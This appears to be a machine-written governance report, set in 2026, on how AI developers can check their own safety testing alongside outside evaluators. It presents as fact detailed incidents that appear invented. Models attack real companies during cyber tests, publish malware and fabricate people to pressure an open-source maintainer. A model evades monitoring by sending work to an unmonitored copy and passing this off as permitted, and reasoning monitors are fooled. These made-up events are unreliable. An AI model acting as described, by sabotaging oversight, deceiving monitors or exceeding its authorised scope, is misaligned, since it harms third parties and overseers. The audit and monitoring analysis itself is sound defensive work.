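Models can do damage during that period. After its agents broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing. It now encrypts saved copies of Astra and monitors every session in which Astra models use tools, with an alarm that calls staff who can stop the work. OpenAI also requires a model of this kind to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. It paused work that didn't meet the new rules.

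No outsider covers this period, so the quality of the monitoring matters a great deal. OpenAI tested it by telling Astra to complete an ordinary coding job while secretly committing sabotage, such as disabling a monitor or copying protected model weights. A sensitive monitor that could see all the model's reasoning and actions caught nearly every attempt, but the system in everyday use sometimes failed to give an attempt the priority that alerts the security team. In one run, Astra sent work to an unmonitored copy of a model and passed this off as a permitted test. Astra did all this on instruction, and OpenAI found it less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules unprompted, but a company still shouldn't assume that its monitoring will catch everything.

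A developer can shorten the gap by inviting evaluators before staff start using a model widely, instead of shortly before the public launch. It can also ask them to attack the monitoring system. This system probably changes less often than the models it monitors, so an outsider's findings about it should stay useful longer.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's written arguments that the risk from its models is low. A reviewer can accept such an argument's conclusion and still find its reasoning weak, as METR seems to have done in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's safety assessment for Claude Opus 4.6. According to Foxxe Labs' *Major Safety Issues Found in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 Following Independent Review*, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but thought several claims needed stronger analysis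 and more experiments. This account is second-hand, and its headline is much more alarming than the verdict it describes.

Even if Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 is right, its reasons matter for the next model. The conclusion could be right partly because Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough to do much harm. A more capable model would lack that protection, so any weakness in the rest of the argument would matter. The review also came out weeks after the public had started using Opus 4.6, too late to influence that release.

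The effect of METR's criticism is unclear. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause a catastrophe from very low to low, and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. METR's arguments may have contributed, but Anthropic didn't mention them in its explanation. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing METR's objections with its response to each, as OpenAI did with the recommendations it received on gpt-oss.

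### Evidence of substitution in AI testing

No published study appears to have measured whether AI developers do less testing because outsiders test too, and system cards can't settle it.

The pattern in the Astra card looks slightly more like complementarity. OpenAI reports ten internal tests for biology, and for cyber it reports six automated tests plus long attempts by its own experts. Outsiders tested both risks. It reports five internal tests for AI research automation, which no outsider tested. But OpenAI probably invites more outsiders and does more of its own testing where it thinks the danger is greatest, which would produce the same pattern.

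OpenAI did retire several tests, but none of its stated reasons involved outsiders. It said that models had reached the top scores on some tests and that others had flaws. In one biology test, the model had to work out which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some versions of the model learned from a label containing "single_true" that exactly one would.

Anthropic's nuclear arrangement is the closest example in these documents of outside tests replacing a developer's own, but as far as the public record shows, the company had no earlier nuclear tests to replace.

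## Checking the outside evaluator's test environment

A developer that brings in an outside evaluator also has to verify the evaluator's test environment. Testers usually switch off a model's safeguards before measuring how well it can carry out a cyberattack, so only the test environment keeps the model from reaching other people's computers. In 2026 several developers learned that an environment they had trusted was connected to the open internet.

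### The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular

Irregular builds some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but Irregular's environment did give it access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and a misconfiguration that neither knew about.

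Some models that got stuck on the simulated target searched elsewhere and found real systems, which they mostly treated as part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

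| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of these three incidents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins reviewing its own tests, sees signs of internet access and stops all its cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies the three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and tries to reach the three organisations |
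| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |

The review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six involved intrusions, four of them against the same organisation. Anthropic looked for such cases because a competitor had announced a similar problem, and it found them within two days of starting to look. The first two organisations it contacted hadn't noticed the intrusions, so they could not have warned Anthropic.

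Anthropic lists several checks that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Someone could have tested every route to the internet before the evaluations began, or watched the logs while they ran. Both companies could have read the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly afterwards. It might also have helped to tell the model more clearly that it had internet access and which systems it was allowed to attack. Either company could have taken most of these ordinary precautions without the other.

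Anthropic decided to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a good rule for shared work, because a company that fixes only its own part may leave a gap between its part and the other company's. If both companies follow the rule, they will duplicate some checks, but that does little harm compared with a break-in. The rule does require Anthropic to do the checking. The company has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards, but if nobody verified that partners met them, Anthropic would still be relying on its partners.

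### A fourth incident and a revised explanation

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 9 September 2026) added a January case that the company's first review had missed. The case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and brought the total to seven runs. The first review had relied on an AI agent to search for incidents, and the agent overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for an independent investigation by METR. Preparing for the outside investigation therefore improved Anthropic's own checking before METR had produced any findings, which is a small example of how the two can complement each other.

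Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to read. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is fairly reassuring, though Anthropic's own model did most of the reading.

The company also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. By September it thought the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task. Mythos 5 kept attacking when researchers edited the transcript to make the environment look more real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers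 added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Clearer instructions would therefore have restrained some models better than others, and they can't replace a closed network.

METR's investigation covers all four incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement's first term was eight weeks and could be extended. METR doesn't appear to have published any findings from the investigation by 5 November 2026. The latest entry in its list of updates on that date was a review of how far Anthropic has automated its research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's work on that subject is separate from its investigation of the hacking incidents.

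Another METR review deals with misalignment at Anthropic but is separate from the investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's August risk report. For now, the public explanation of the four incidents comes from Anthropic and Irregular, the two organisations whose checks failed.

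### The same evaluator at other developers

The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that OpenAI and Meta, like Anthropic, said their models had reached the public internet during Irregular's tests and attacked outside networks. All three developers blamed a misconfigured environment. Google later also reported an incident in a test involving Irregular. This is a common-mode failure, since one evaluator's mistake got past the checks of all these competing companies.

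The developers reported different numbers and kinds of incidents. Meta said one of its models had breached a company, OpenAI described something similar, and Anthropic found incidents of several kinds. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, from August, nevertheless treats all the disclosures as one underlying issue that came from a single test scenario. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name that matched a real website, and their background check missed the site because it was little known.

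That explanation is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents arose in a different scenario and only one involved a shared name. Irregular may have been describing only the incident that several customers had in common. The difference affects what to fix, because a better name would have prevented only the attacks on that one company, while closing the connection would have prevented all the incidents Anthropic found.

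Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. He also criticised Irregular's account for giving no dates and naming nobody responsible for the fixes, so outsiders can't check whether it has made them. Irregular had waited for its customers to publish first, and confidentiality may have limited what it could add. But a developer deciding whether to use Irregular again needs those details, and should ask for them privately if they aren't public.

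A developer might reasonably assume that an evaluator used by all its competitors is sound because one of them would have checked. There is no evidence that anyone at these companies thought this way. If they did, they were relying on each other like the firms at Grenfell Tower, where each expected another to object. One developer could have protected the rest by testing the connection and telling Irregular.

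### The UK AI Security Institute's own incident

AISI had its own incident in the same month. It has no products to sell and is more independent of developers than a company they pay, but its test environment was also open to the internet. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

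In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Unlike at Irregular, where there had been a misunderstanding, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access because models needed to download tools and real attackers have the internet too. The institute had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. It also hadn't told the models what they were forbidden to do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits.

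Instructions alone might not have stopped Mythos 5. AISI and Anthropic published further analyses on 23 October. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, AISI found that the model continued even when told that its target was a real person unrelated to the test. Anthropic replayed the run from one point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays. Three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent of replays. An evaluator that had used the same environment safely with those models could easily have thought it safe for Mythos 5.

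Within about a week of the discovery, AISI published the number of runs, the models involved and its own mistakes, which is more than Irregular has disclosed. AISI also said it planned to have METR review the incident. METR runs evaluations too, so the same questions apply to it. In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of models hacking third parties, but also that in March attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models. A developer should therefore check the test environment of any evaluator that will run its model without safeguards, whether the evaluator is a company, a non-profit or a government institute.

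### A procedure for tests that two organisations share

The two cases suggest a procedure that a developer could write into its agreement with any evaluator.

1. List every control in writing, with its correct setting and the person responsible for it at each organisation.
2. Have the developer test the environment's isolation before each run.
3. Monitor the run live, and block anything outside its limits.
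4. Have both organisations review the logs afterwards, separately.
5. Name someone at each organisation who can stop the test without the other's agreement.

The written list should cover at least internet access, the names of fictional targets, how the instructions describe the model's surroundings, and who watches the logs. Irregular now plans to document each test's set-up with its customers. If Anthropic and Irregular had intended different settings for internet access, writing the setting down would have exposed the disagreement before anyone ran a model. It would not have revealed a setting that both had agreed on but someone had entered wrongly. At AISI, a named owner required to renew the permission for each new model might have withdrawn it before Mythos 5 arrived.

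An isolation test would have caught the open connection in all four of Anthropic's incidents, if the connection was already open when the run began. The developer can run a simple program on every machine the model will be able to use to see whether it can contact a server the developer owns. If it can, the run doesn't start. This should take minutes, while the runs that went wrong at Anthropic lasted about 10 to 34 hours. The developer should do this itself instead of asking the evaluator whether the network is closed, because asking a question that contains the expected answer can lead to the kind of primed check that nurses gave one another in Sydney.

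The test has to come before each run because environments change. Fictional website names also need rechecking, since someone may have registered one after the evaluator chose it. A test for complete isolation would not have helped AISI, which wanted its models to have internet access. When a model needs the internet, the developer and evaluator can agree on a short list of permitted sites and test that everything else is blocked. AISI is building network controls of this kind.

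Cutting off internet access also has a drawback, because evaluators may then underestimate what a model can do. Irregular argues that some tests are unrealistic without the internet. It has a point, since OpenAI's staff found an ability in GPT-6 Astra that Irregular had missed, and only OpenAI's test gave the model access to the web. Even so, AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that by November Anthropic had also temporarily stopped many tests that gave models internet access and was monitoring the remaining web-search tests live.

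Live monitoring could have interrupted Anthropic's runs at the first contact with an outside system. AISI's models began misbehaving on 25 July, and its general security monitoring raised the alarm three days later, but monitoring built for the evaluation could have done so sooner. Irregular says such monitoring is difficult because a model in a hacking test constantly behaves suspiciously, and fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations went wrong. But any outside connection is a fault in an environment that should be closed, and monitoring can detect one without interpreting the model's behaviour.

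Monitors that read the model's reasoning are less dependable for this purpose. When Anthropic ran a new set of them on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them, too, to treat the environment as simulated. The company's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The evaluator and developer should therefore watch network traffic directly, whatever else they monitor.

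Reviewing the logs catches what the live monitor misses, though only after the damage is done. A review in January could have found the first incident in time to close the connection about three months before the next one. Reading a sample isn't enough, because only six of the 141,006 runs were bad, and someone who read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random would have had only a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of them. A simple search of every log for outside addresses is a much better use of the time. The two organisations should also search separately before comparing results, since Anthropic's first search shows how easily one method can miss a whole set of transcripts.

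A person with the authority to stop the test would have changed little in July, because both organisations acted quickly once they knew. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it saw the first signs, and AISI ended its runs within about an hour. The authority matters more when an alarm sounds at night, or when an evaluator has two or three days to finish before a launch. The same person should also have to tell the other organisation immediately. Anthropic identified its incidents on a Friday and notified Irregular on the Monday. If Irregular was running similar tests for another developer that weekend, it had no warning from Anthropic to stop them.

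## Building internal verification that would hold without the outsider

When Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations in July 2026, it lost the use of Irregular's tests along with its own. An evaluator can also drop out because it lacks money or staff. A developer's own checking should be good enough to continue without the evaluator, and someone has to test whether it is before the evaluator leaves.

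### What an internal audit unit does

The people who run a developer's safety tests are badly placed to judge how good those tests are. Schuett would give that job to internal audit, the third of a company's three lines, which typically reports to the board's audit committee. Outside directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. Schuett's example is OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. Some directors reportedly felt he had withheld important information. Schuett doesn't claim internal auditors would have changed the outcome, since many details weren't public when he wrote.

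Internal auditors look for reasons why safety tests might mislead, rather than repeating every test. Staff may never have tested for some capability, or researchers in a hurry to release a model may play down a worrying result. Schuett suggests that auditors examine how the company chooses its tests, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge interpretations that seem biased. They could also use early results to predict later ones, which would show managers how far to trust a test. He would also let staff take concerns about misconduct to the audit team, because it is independent of their managers but can keep a sensitive matter inside the company.

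Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide the auditors' work into three levels. At the model level, auditors ask whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what the model can do and whether its filters hold up under attack. These audits give the most direct evidence of danger but go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. At the system level, auditors check, for example, who can copy the model's weights, whether the logs record what they should, and whether staff could contain an incident. At the governance level, they examine who decides on a release and what that person knows. Findings about governance stay valid longest, but documented policies don't guarantee good practice. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had documented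 policies for handling incidents and still suffered a breach in 2017 through known weaknesses it hadn't patched.

Some of the checks they propose are simple and hard to cheat. An auditor can check whether the model that staff tested has the same digital fingerprint as the one the company released. An auditor can also search the records for a time when the safety framework stopped or changed a release. If there isn't one, every model may have been safe enough, or the framework may never have constrained anyone. Looking for releases that went ahead despite unresolved objections would help to determine which explanation is right.

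Professional standards entitle internal auditors to see everything they need, which at an AI developer could include model weights. To limit the risk of theft, Gomez and colleagues suggest tiers of access. General auditors would read policies and governance documents on the company's ordinary computers. Technical auditors would examine weights and the logs of simulated attacks in a "clean room", a computing environment with no connection to outside networks and no way to copy data out. If managers refuse access, the auditors should tell the board that they can give only limited assurance.

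Audit schedules also fit poorly with the pace of AI development. In most industries, auditors examine high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major AI models are released roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit of capability testing would happen about once every three releases. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. They would keep yearly audits for governance, audit the riskiest areas more often after an incident or an unexpected jump in capability, and automate checks on things like access and logging.

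### Independence and knowledge of the work

An auditor who has just left the testing team will know where the tests are weak, but may be reluctant to criticise their own work. A career auditor from a bank doesn't have that attachment, but may not recognise a bad test. Schuett found few people with both sets of skills and recommends training some from each background. Gomez and colleagues add that former safety staff need a cooling-off period before they audit controls they helped design.

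A developer could instead hire an outside firm to do all its internal auditing. The firm would bring experience and look more independent, but it would have to learn the developer's systems from scratch, and the developer would have to share its secrets with the firm. Like an external evaluator, the firm could also leave. Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible option is a permanent head of audit, employed by the developer, who brings in specialists for particular jobs. A company can also start with contractors and build up its own staff. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, later combined contractors with employees, and by 2024 did most of the work itself.

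Reporting to the board doesn't guarantee independence, because senior managers often find informal ways to influence their auditors, as Schuett acknowledges. A board can make this harder by controlling the head of audit's pay and dismissal. Otherwise the auditors could face the same pressure over pay as the FAA's representatives at Boeing.

It is also unclear how much difference the unit would make. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but well-run companies may be more likely to pay for internal audit. Nobody has studied its effect at a frontier AI developer, because no such developer appeared to have an internal audit unit when he wrote.

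### What developers have now

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company does several things an internal audit unit would do, but the policy's governance measures don't include such a unit. Staff regularly review how the company carries out the policy. They can report possible breaches anonymously, and the board receives a quarterly update on these reports. At least 200 employees see the full text of each risk report, the company's periodic assessment of the dangers from its models. Anthropic also has a team whose job is to show how its alignment methods could fail. In 2025 that team reviewed the company's first sabotage risk report, alongside METR's outside review.

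Anthropic's board usually learns of a risk report after management has acted on it. The company's experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. They then send the report and the criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can elect some of the directors. The board has to approve the report only if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers pose similar risks anyway. Seeing the internal criticism must help the directors, but they have no auditor of their own to tell them how far to trust the report.

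Outsiders fill only part of this gap. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether they worked, so a test run on time would pass the review even if it missed a dangerous ability. A full outside review of a risk report is compulsory only if a model can automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research centre GovAI, calls that level of capability a very high bar. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review in other cases, but if it doesn't, the company's own assessment may be the only one.

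Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy shows that a developer can find shortfalls in its own work. Anthropic (2026) lists four in its online change log. Staff finished one set of evaluations three days late and replaced an autonomy test that the policy specified. Some evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, which can make it look less capable than it is. In one field, staff had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin that the policy required.

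Anthropic deserves credit for looking for these lapses and publishing them. But in three of the four cases the remedy included rewriting the policy, for example by allowing six months between evaluations instead of three. Anthropic argued, reasonably, that rushing tests makes them worse. Still, when a company breaks its own rule and concludes that the rule was at fault, its directors should hear from someone who had no part in breaking the rule or reaching that conclusion.

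Anthropic intends to improve its internal search for jailbreaks until its staff do better than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find flaws. Achieving this would greatly help the company check its own systems without outsiders. But it could also meet the goal by letting the bounty programmes shrink, and comparing how many jailbreaks each group found wouldn't show what both had missed.

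Other developers have promised something closer to internal audit. On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that each company should have an internal team that checks whether its safety controls work, and that an independent committee of the board should receive reports from internal and external auditors. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains. It also sets no detailed standard for what auditors must test, so a company could comply by building a serious audit unit or by renaming an existing team.

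### Recording internal results before the outsider reports

An internal team that has seen an outsider's findings can no longer tell what it would have found alone. It should finish its tests, write down the results and its conclusion, and give a dated copy to internal audit before any outside results arrive. The evaluator does the same, and the auditors open the two records together. The developer's team can also send the evaluator a digital fingerprint of its file, which reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if anyone changed the file.

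The sealed record should include tests that found nothing and a forecast of what the outsider will find. If staff find a fault that could hurt someone immediately, such as an open internet connection in a hacking test, they should report it at once, before the record is opened, and note when they found it.

Anthropic sends a risk report to its outside reviewers within a week of sending it to the board, and asks for their comments within 30 days. It hopes to have the outside review finished before the board considers the report. That order would better inform the directors, but the report's authors might start leaving weak points for the reviewers to catch. Internal audit could check for this by holding a sealed copy of the authors' own assessment.

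### Setting release criteria without an outside pass

A developer should write its release criteria as if no external evaluator will test the model. A bad result from an evaluator can then stop a release, but a good one can't make up for an internal test that the model failed or that nobody ran. These criteria set the kind of minimum that prevented slackening in the earlier illustration.

It also stops a developer from reading too much into a brief examination. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and finding nothing alarming in that time is weak evidence for a decision about a model that powerful.

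Developers cannot run some tests themselves, such as those that need classified knowledge of nuclear weapons. The criteria should name these exceptions and state what the company will do if the outside result doesn't arrive. The safest choice is to wait. A director can test the arrangement by asking the safety lead what would happen to the next release if every evaluator withdrew tomorrow. If staff would have to invent new tests in a hurry, the company relies on the evaluators more than its criteria indicate.

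### Planting faults for staff to find

Nobody knows how many real faults a model has, so the number staff find is a poor measure of how well they search. Internal auditors can plant faults and count how many staff find. If staff find 14 of 20 planted faults, their detection rate is about 70 per cent. Repeating the exercise with faults of similar difficulty after an external evaluator arrives would show whether the rate has changed.

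For example, auditors could train a copy of a model to give dangerous answers whenever a prompt contains a particular phrase. They could alter a scoring program to make a model look safer than it is, or give a test environment internet access it shouldn't have, with nothing dangerous running inside. OpenAI did something similar when it tested its monitoring system with deliberate sabotage by Astra.

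Planted faults are a hazard if someone forgets one. The auditors should work on copies, keep a sealed list of every change, and confirm before release that none has reached the real model. Staff can know that the company plants faults, but not when or where. They may search harder as a result, which is good as long as they don't do so only during the exercise.

The method's main weakness is that someone had to think of each fault. A team might find nearly every planted fault and still miss a kind of failure that nobody at the company has imagined. Auditors can reduce this problem by asking an outside evaluator to design some of the faults and by reusing real faults that the company's tests missed in the past.

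### Tracing the faults that only outsiders found

Whenever an external evaluator finds a fault the staff missed, internal audit should treat it as the failure of an internal control and find out why the control failed. Fixing only the model, which is the natural response, leaves the company's checking as weak as before.

Better tests would help if nobody had a test for the fault or if the test was too easy. But staff may have found the fault and failed to persuade anyone that it mattered. New tests would not have helped with the Boeing 737 MAX, because a test pilot had already discovered the danger in a simulator.

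After staff repair a control, they should test it against the original fault, as Anthropic did when it ran new monitors on its old transcripts. Gomez and colleagues give an invented example of how auditors might record such repairs. In the example, a company had deleted the logs of an incident under its normal rules before investigators could use them. The auditors recommend keeping the logs of suspicious sessions for longer, and the record includes management's response, the team responsible and a deadline, so that someone can check later whether the change was made.

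If managers punish the testing team each time an outside evaluator finds something it missed, the team will learn to argue that the findings aren't real faults, or that the evaluator shouldn't have looked there. The company should accept consequences such as a late launch without penalising staff who explain candidly what they missed.

### Estimating the faults that nobody found

Comparing the two sealed records also gives an estimate of how many faults neither record contains. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in a second catch are marked.

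Suppose a developer's staff find 40 faults and outside evaluators find 30, with 20 faults on both lists. The staff found two-thirds of the outsiders' faults. If they found the same share of all faults, their 40 are two-thirds of the total, so there are 60 in all. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives the same result: 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The two groups found 50 different faults, which leaves about ten that nobody found.

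| | Staff found | Outsiders found | Both found | Staff's detection rate | Estimated total | Found by nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 40 | 30 | 20 | 67% | 60 | 10 |
| Second year | 24 | 30 | 9 | 30% | 80 | 35 |

In the second year, the outsiders again find 30 faults, but the staff's count drops from 40 to 24. The staff find only nine of the outsiders' 30 faults, and the estimated total rises to 80. The models therefore appear to have more faults than before, though a manager who looked only at the two counts might conclude that they are getting safer.

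A fall from 20 in 30 to nine in 30 would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred. The method is much less dependable with smaller numbers. If the outsiders had found only ten faults each year, and the staff's share had fallen from seven to three, a difference that large would happen by chance nearly one time in five. A developer with few faults to count should combine several releases before drawing a conclusion.

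Shared blind spots make the estimated total too low. The calculation assumes that the faults outsiders find are no easier for the staff to find than any others, but obvious faults tend to end up on both lists. Suppose there were 100 faults in the first year, and 40 of them appeared only when the model believed nobody was testing it. Neither group could find those 40, so both lists would be the same as before and the estimate would still be 60. The staff would have found 40 per cent of the faults, not 67. The trend in the estimated detection rate is therefore more reliable than the rate itself, provided the blind spots stay about the same size.

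The estimate can also be too high. If the staff concentrate on biology and the outsiders on cyberattacks, hardly any faults will be on both lists, and the estimated total will be very large even if both groups did excellent work. The lists therefore have to cover the same risks in the same version of the model. The two groups also need to agree beforehand on what counts as one fault, since ten prompts that exploit a single gap in a filter could count as one or ten. They should count serious faults separately so that a long list of trivial ones doesn't hide them.

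Repairs cause the most awkward problem in practice. Developers normally fix the faults they find before they hand a model over, so the evaluator can't find the same ones, and the overlap shrinks towards zero however good the staff are. In the example, the second year's fall could mean only that staff had started repairing faults sooner. To avoid this, the developer can give the evaluator an unrepaired copy of the version its staff tested, but the evaluator also needs time with the final version. If there isn't enough time for both, the final version should take priority, and the developer can test its staff with planted faults instead.

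### Signs that internal checking is shrinking

It may take a year or more to collect enough faults for a useful estimate, but internal audit can look for earlier signs in records that a developer could easily keep. The simplest records are of the staff hours and computing time used for each release's safety tests. A fall in either doesn't prove that checking has got worse, because an automated test may do a week's work in an hour, so auditors should ask which tests account for the fall. Steady figures can also be a bad sign, since a more capable model has more abilities to test.

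It is more telling if staff drop a test soon after an outsider starts running it. The company should keep a list of retired tests, with the date and reason for each. OpenAI has cited top scores and flaws in the tests as reasons for retiring them, and both are good reasons. "The evaluator does this now" is acceptable only if the evaluator has agreed to run the test on every version that matters. Even then, staff should run it occasionally so that they don't forget how.

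Internal test plans may also come to resemble the outsider's. Auditors can count the internal tests that have no outside equivalent and check whether the number falls from one release to the next. They can't rely on the overlap estimate to reveal this, because as the plans converge, both groups find the same faults, which raises the staff's apparent detection rate and lowers the estimated number of undiscovered faults. Planting faults in areas the outsider doesn't examine would expose the problem.

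### The cost of checking twice

The obvious objection to verifying a model both internally and externally is that it wastes scarce experts, since few people can judge, for example, whether a model's advice about a virus would work. Audits also take up the time of the safety staff being audited. Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in OpenAI's risk assessment for GPT-4, and that fixing them could have delayed the release by weeks or months. In an illustrative plan from Gomez and colleagues, three audits take 280 working days, more than a year's work for one person.

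Nobody could have estimated that about ten more faults remained in the first year of the example without the 20 that both groups found, even though finding them twice looks like wasted effort. To get this benefit without repeating everything, the developer's staff could run a random sample of the outsider's tests. They could save full duplication for dangers that would be hard to reverse, such as releasing the weights of a model that could help someone make a weapon. Sealing results, writing down release criteria and listing retired tests take hours rather than months and need hardly any specialist knowledge.

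The objection is stronger in fields with only a few experts. If developers hire them all, outside evaluators will have none, and the public will lose one of its two checks. A developer in such a field should probably employ one or two specialists who can judge the evaluator's work and repeat a small part of it, and leave the rest of the testing to the evaluator.

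## Agreeing access, payment and publication with outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can tell a developer what its own checks missed, but only if the evaluator is free to look and willing to report. Both depend heavily on the contract. The best evidence about contract terms comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed the terms for some pollution auditors and kept the usual terms for others.

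### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat's more polluting plants have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. The auditor spends about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measures its pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator can fine or close a plant that breaks the rules, and auditors who cheat can lose their certificates.

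*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all thought the audit system produced unreliable information. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, in most cases less than the estimated cost of doing one, so some auditors had presumably not taken all the readings they reported.

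Working with the regulator, the researchers chose half of 473 plants at random and changed their audits in four ways over two years. They assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors also learned their pay would depend on their accuracy, as measured by these visits.

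Under the old terms, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29 per cent of audits. Many of these readings were just inside the limit, presumably because a very clean result would have looked suspicious. The new terms cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both sets of terms at once reported more truthfully at the plants with the new terms. Choosing a reputable evaluator may therefore not be enough if a developer gives little thought to the contract.

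The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. If readings followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, which fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for them. In terms of the earlier illustration of a developer and an outsider, the old auditors had a q close to zero, so the penalties hardly mattered. The researchers measured emissions, not how often plants checked themselves, so the result is only indirect evidence that honest audits strengthen internal checking.

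### Applying the new terms to AI

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which helped most. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors. Pollution differs from AI in at least one important way, because a second agency can measure the same chimney again and get close to the true answer.

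Central payment would be the easiest change to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund, and someone else could decide which evaluators to hire. Random assignment is harder because there are so few evaluators and most are specialists. But in Gujarat it helped partly because a plant couldn't dismiss its auditor to get a better report. A fixed term that the developer can't cut short would give an AI evaluator similar protection.

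A second organisation could check tests that produce a score by repeating some of them. For example, it could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's refusal tests, as long as the developer kept an unchanged copy of the model. Repeating the assessment would be less useful for checking a written judgement that a model's intentions seem benign, because two honest experts might disagree.

Paying evaluators for accuracy requires someone to know the right answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which the employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. The faults that internal auditors could plant to test a developer's staff would also test outside evaluators in this way.

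### Four levels of assurance

The contract also determines how much a reader can conclude from an evaluator's report. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this explicit. Level 1, which they recommend as a baseline for all frontier AI, reflects the best of current practice. At this level, the auditor works largely from what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about one system.

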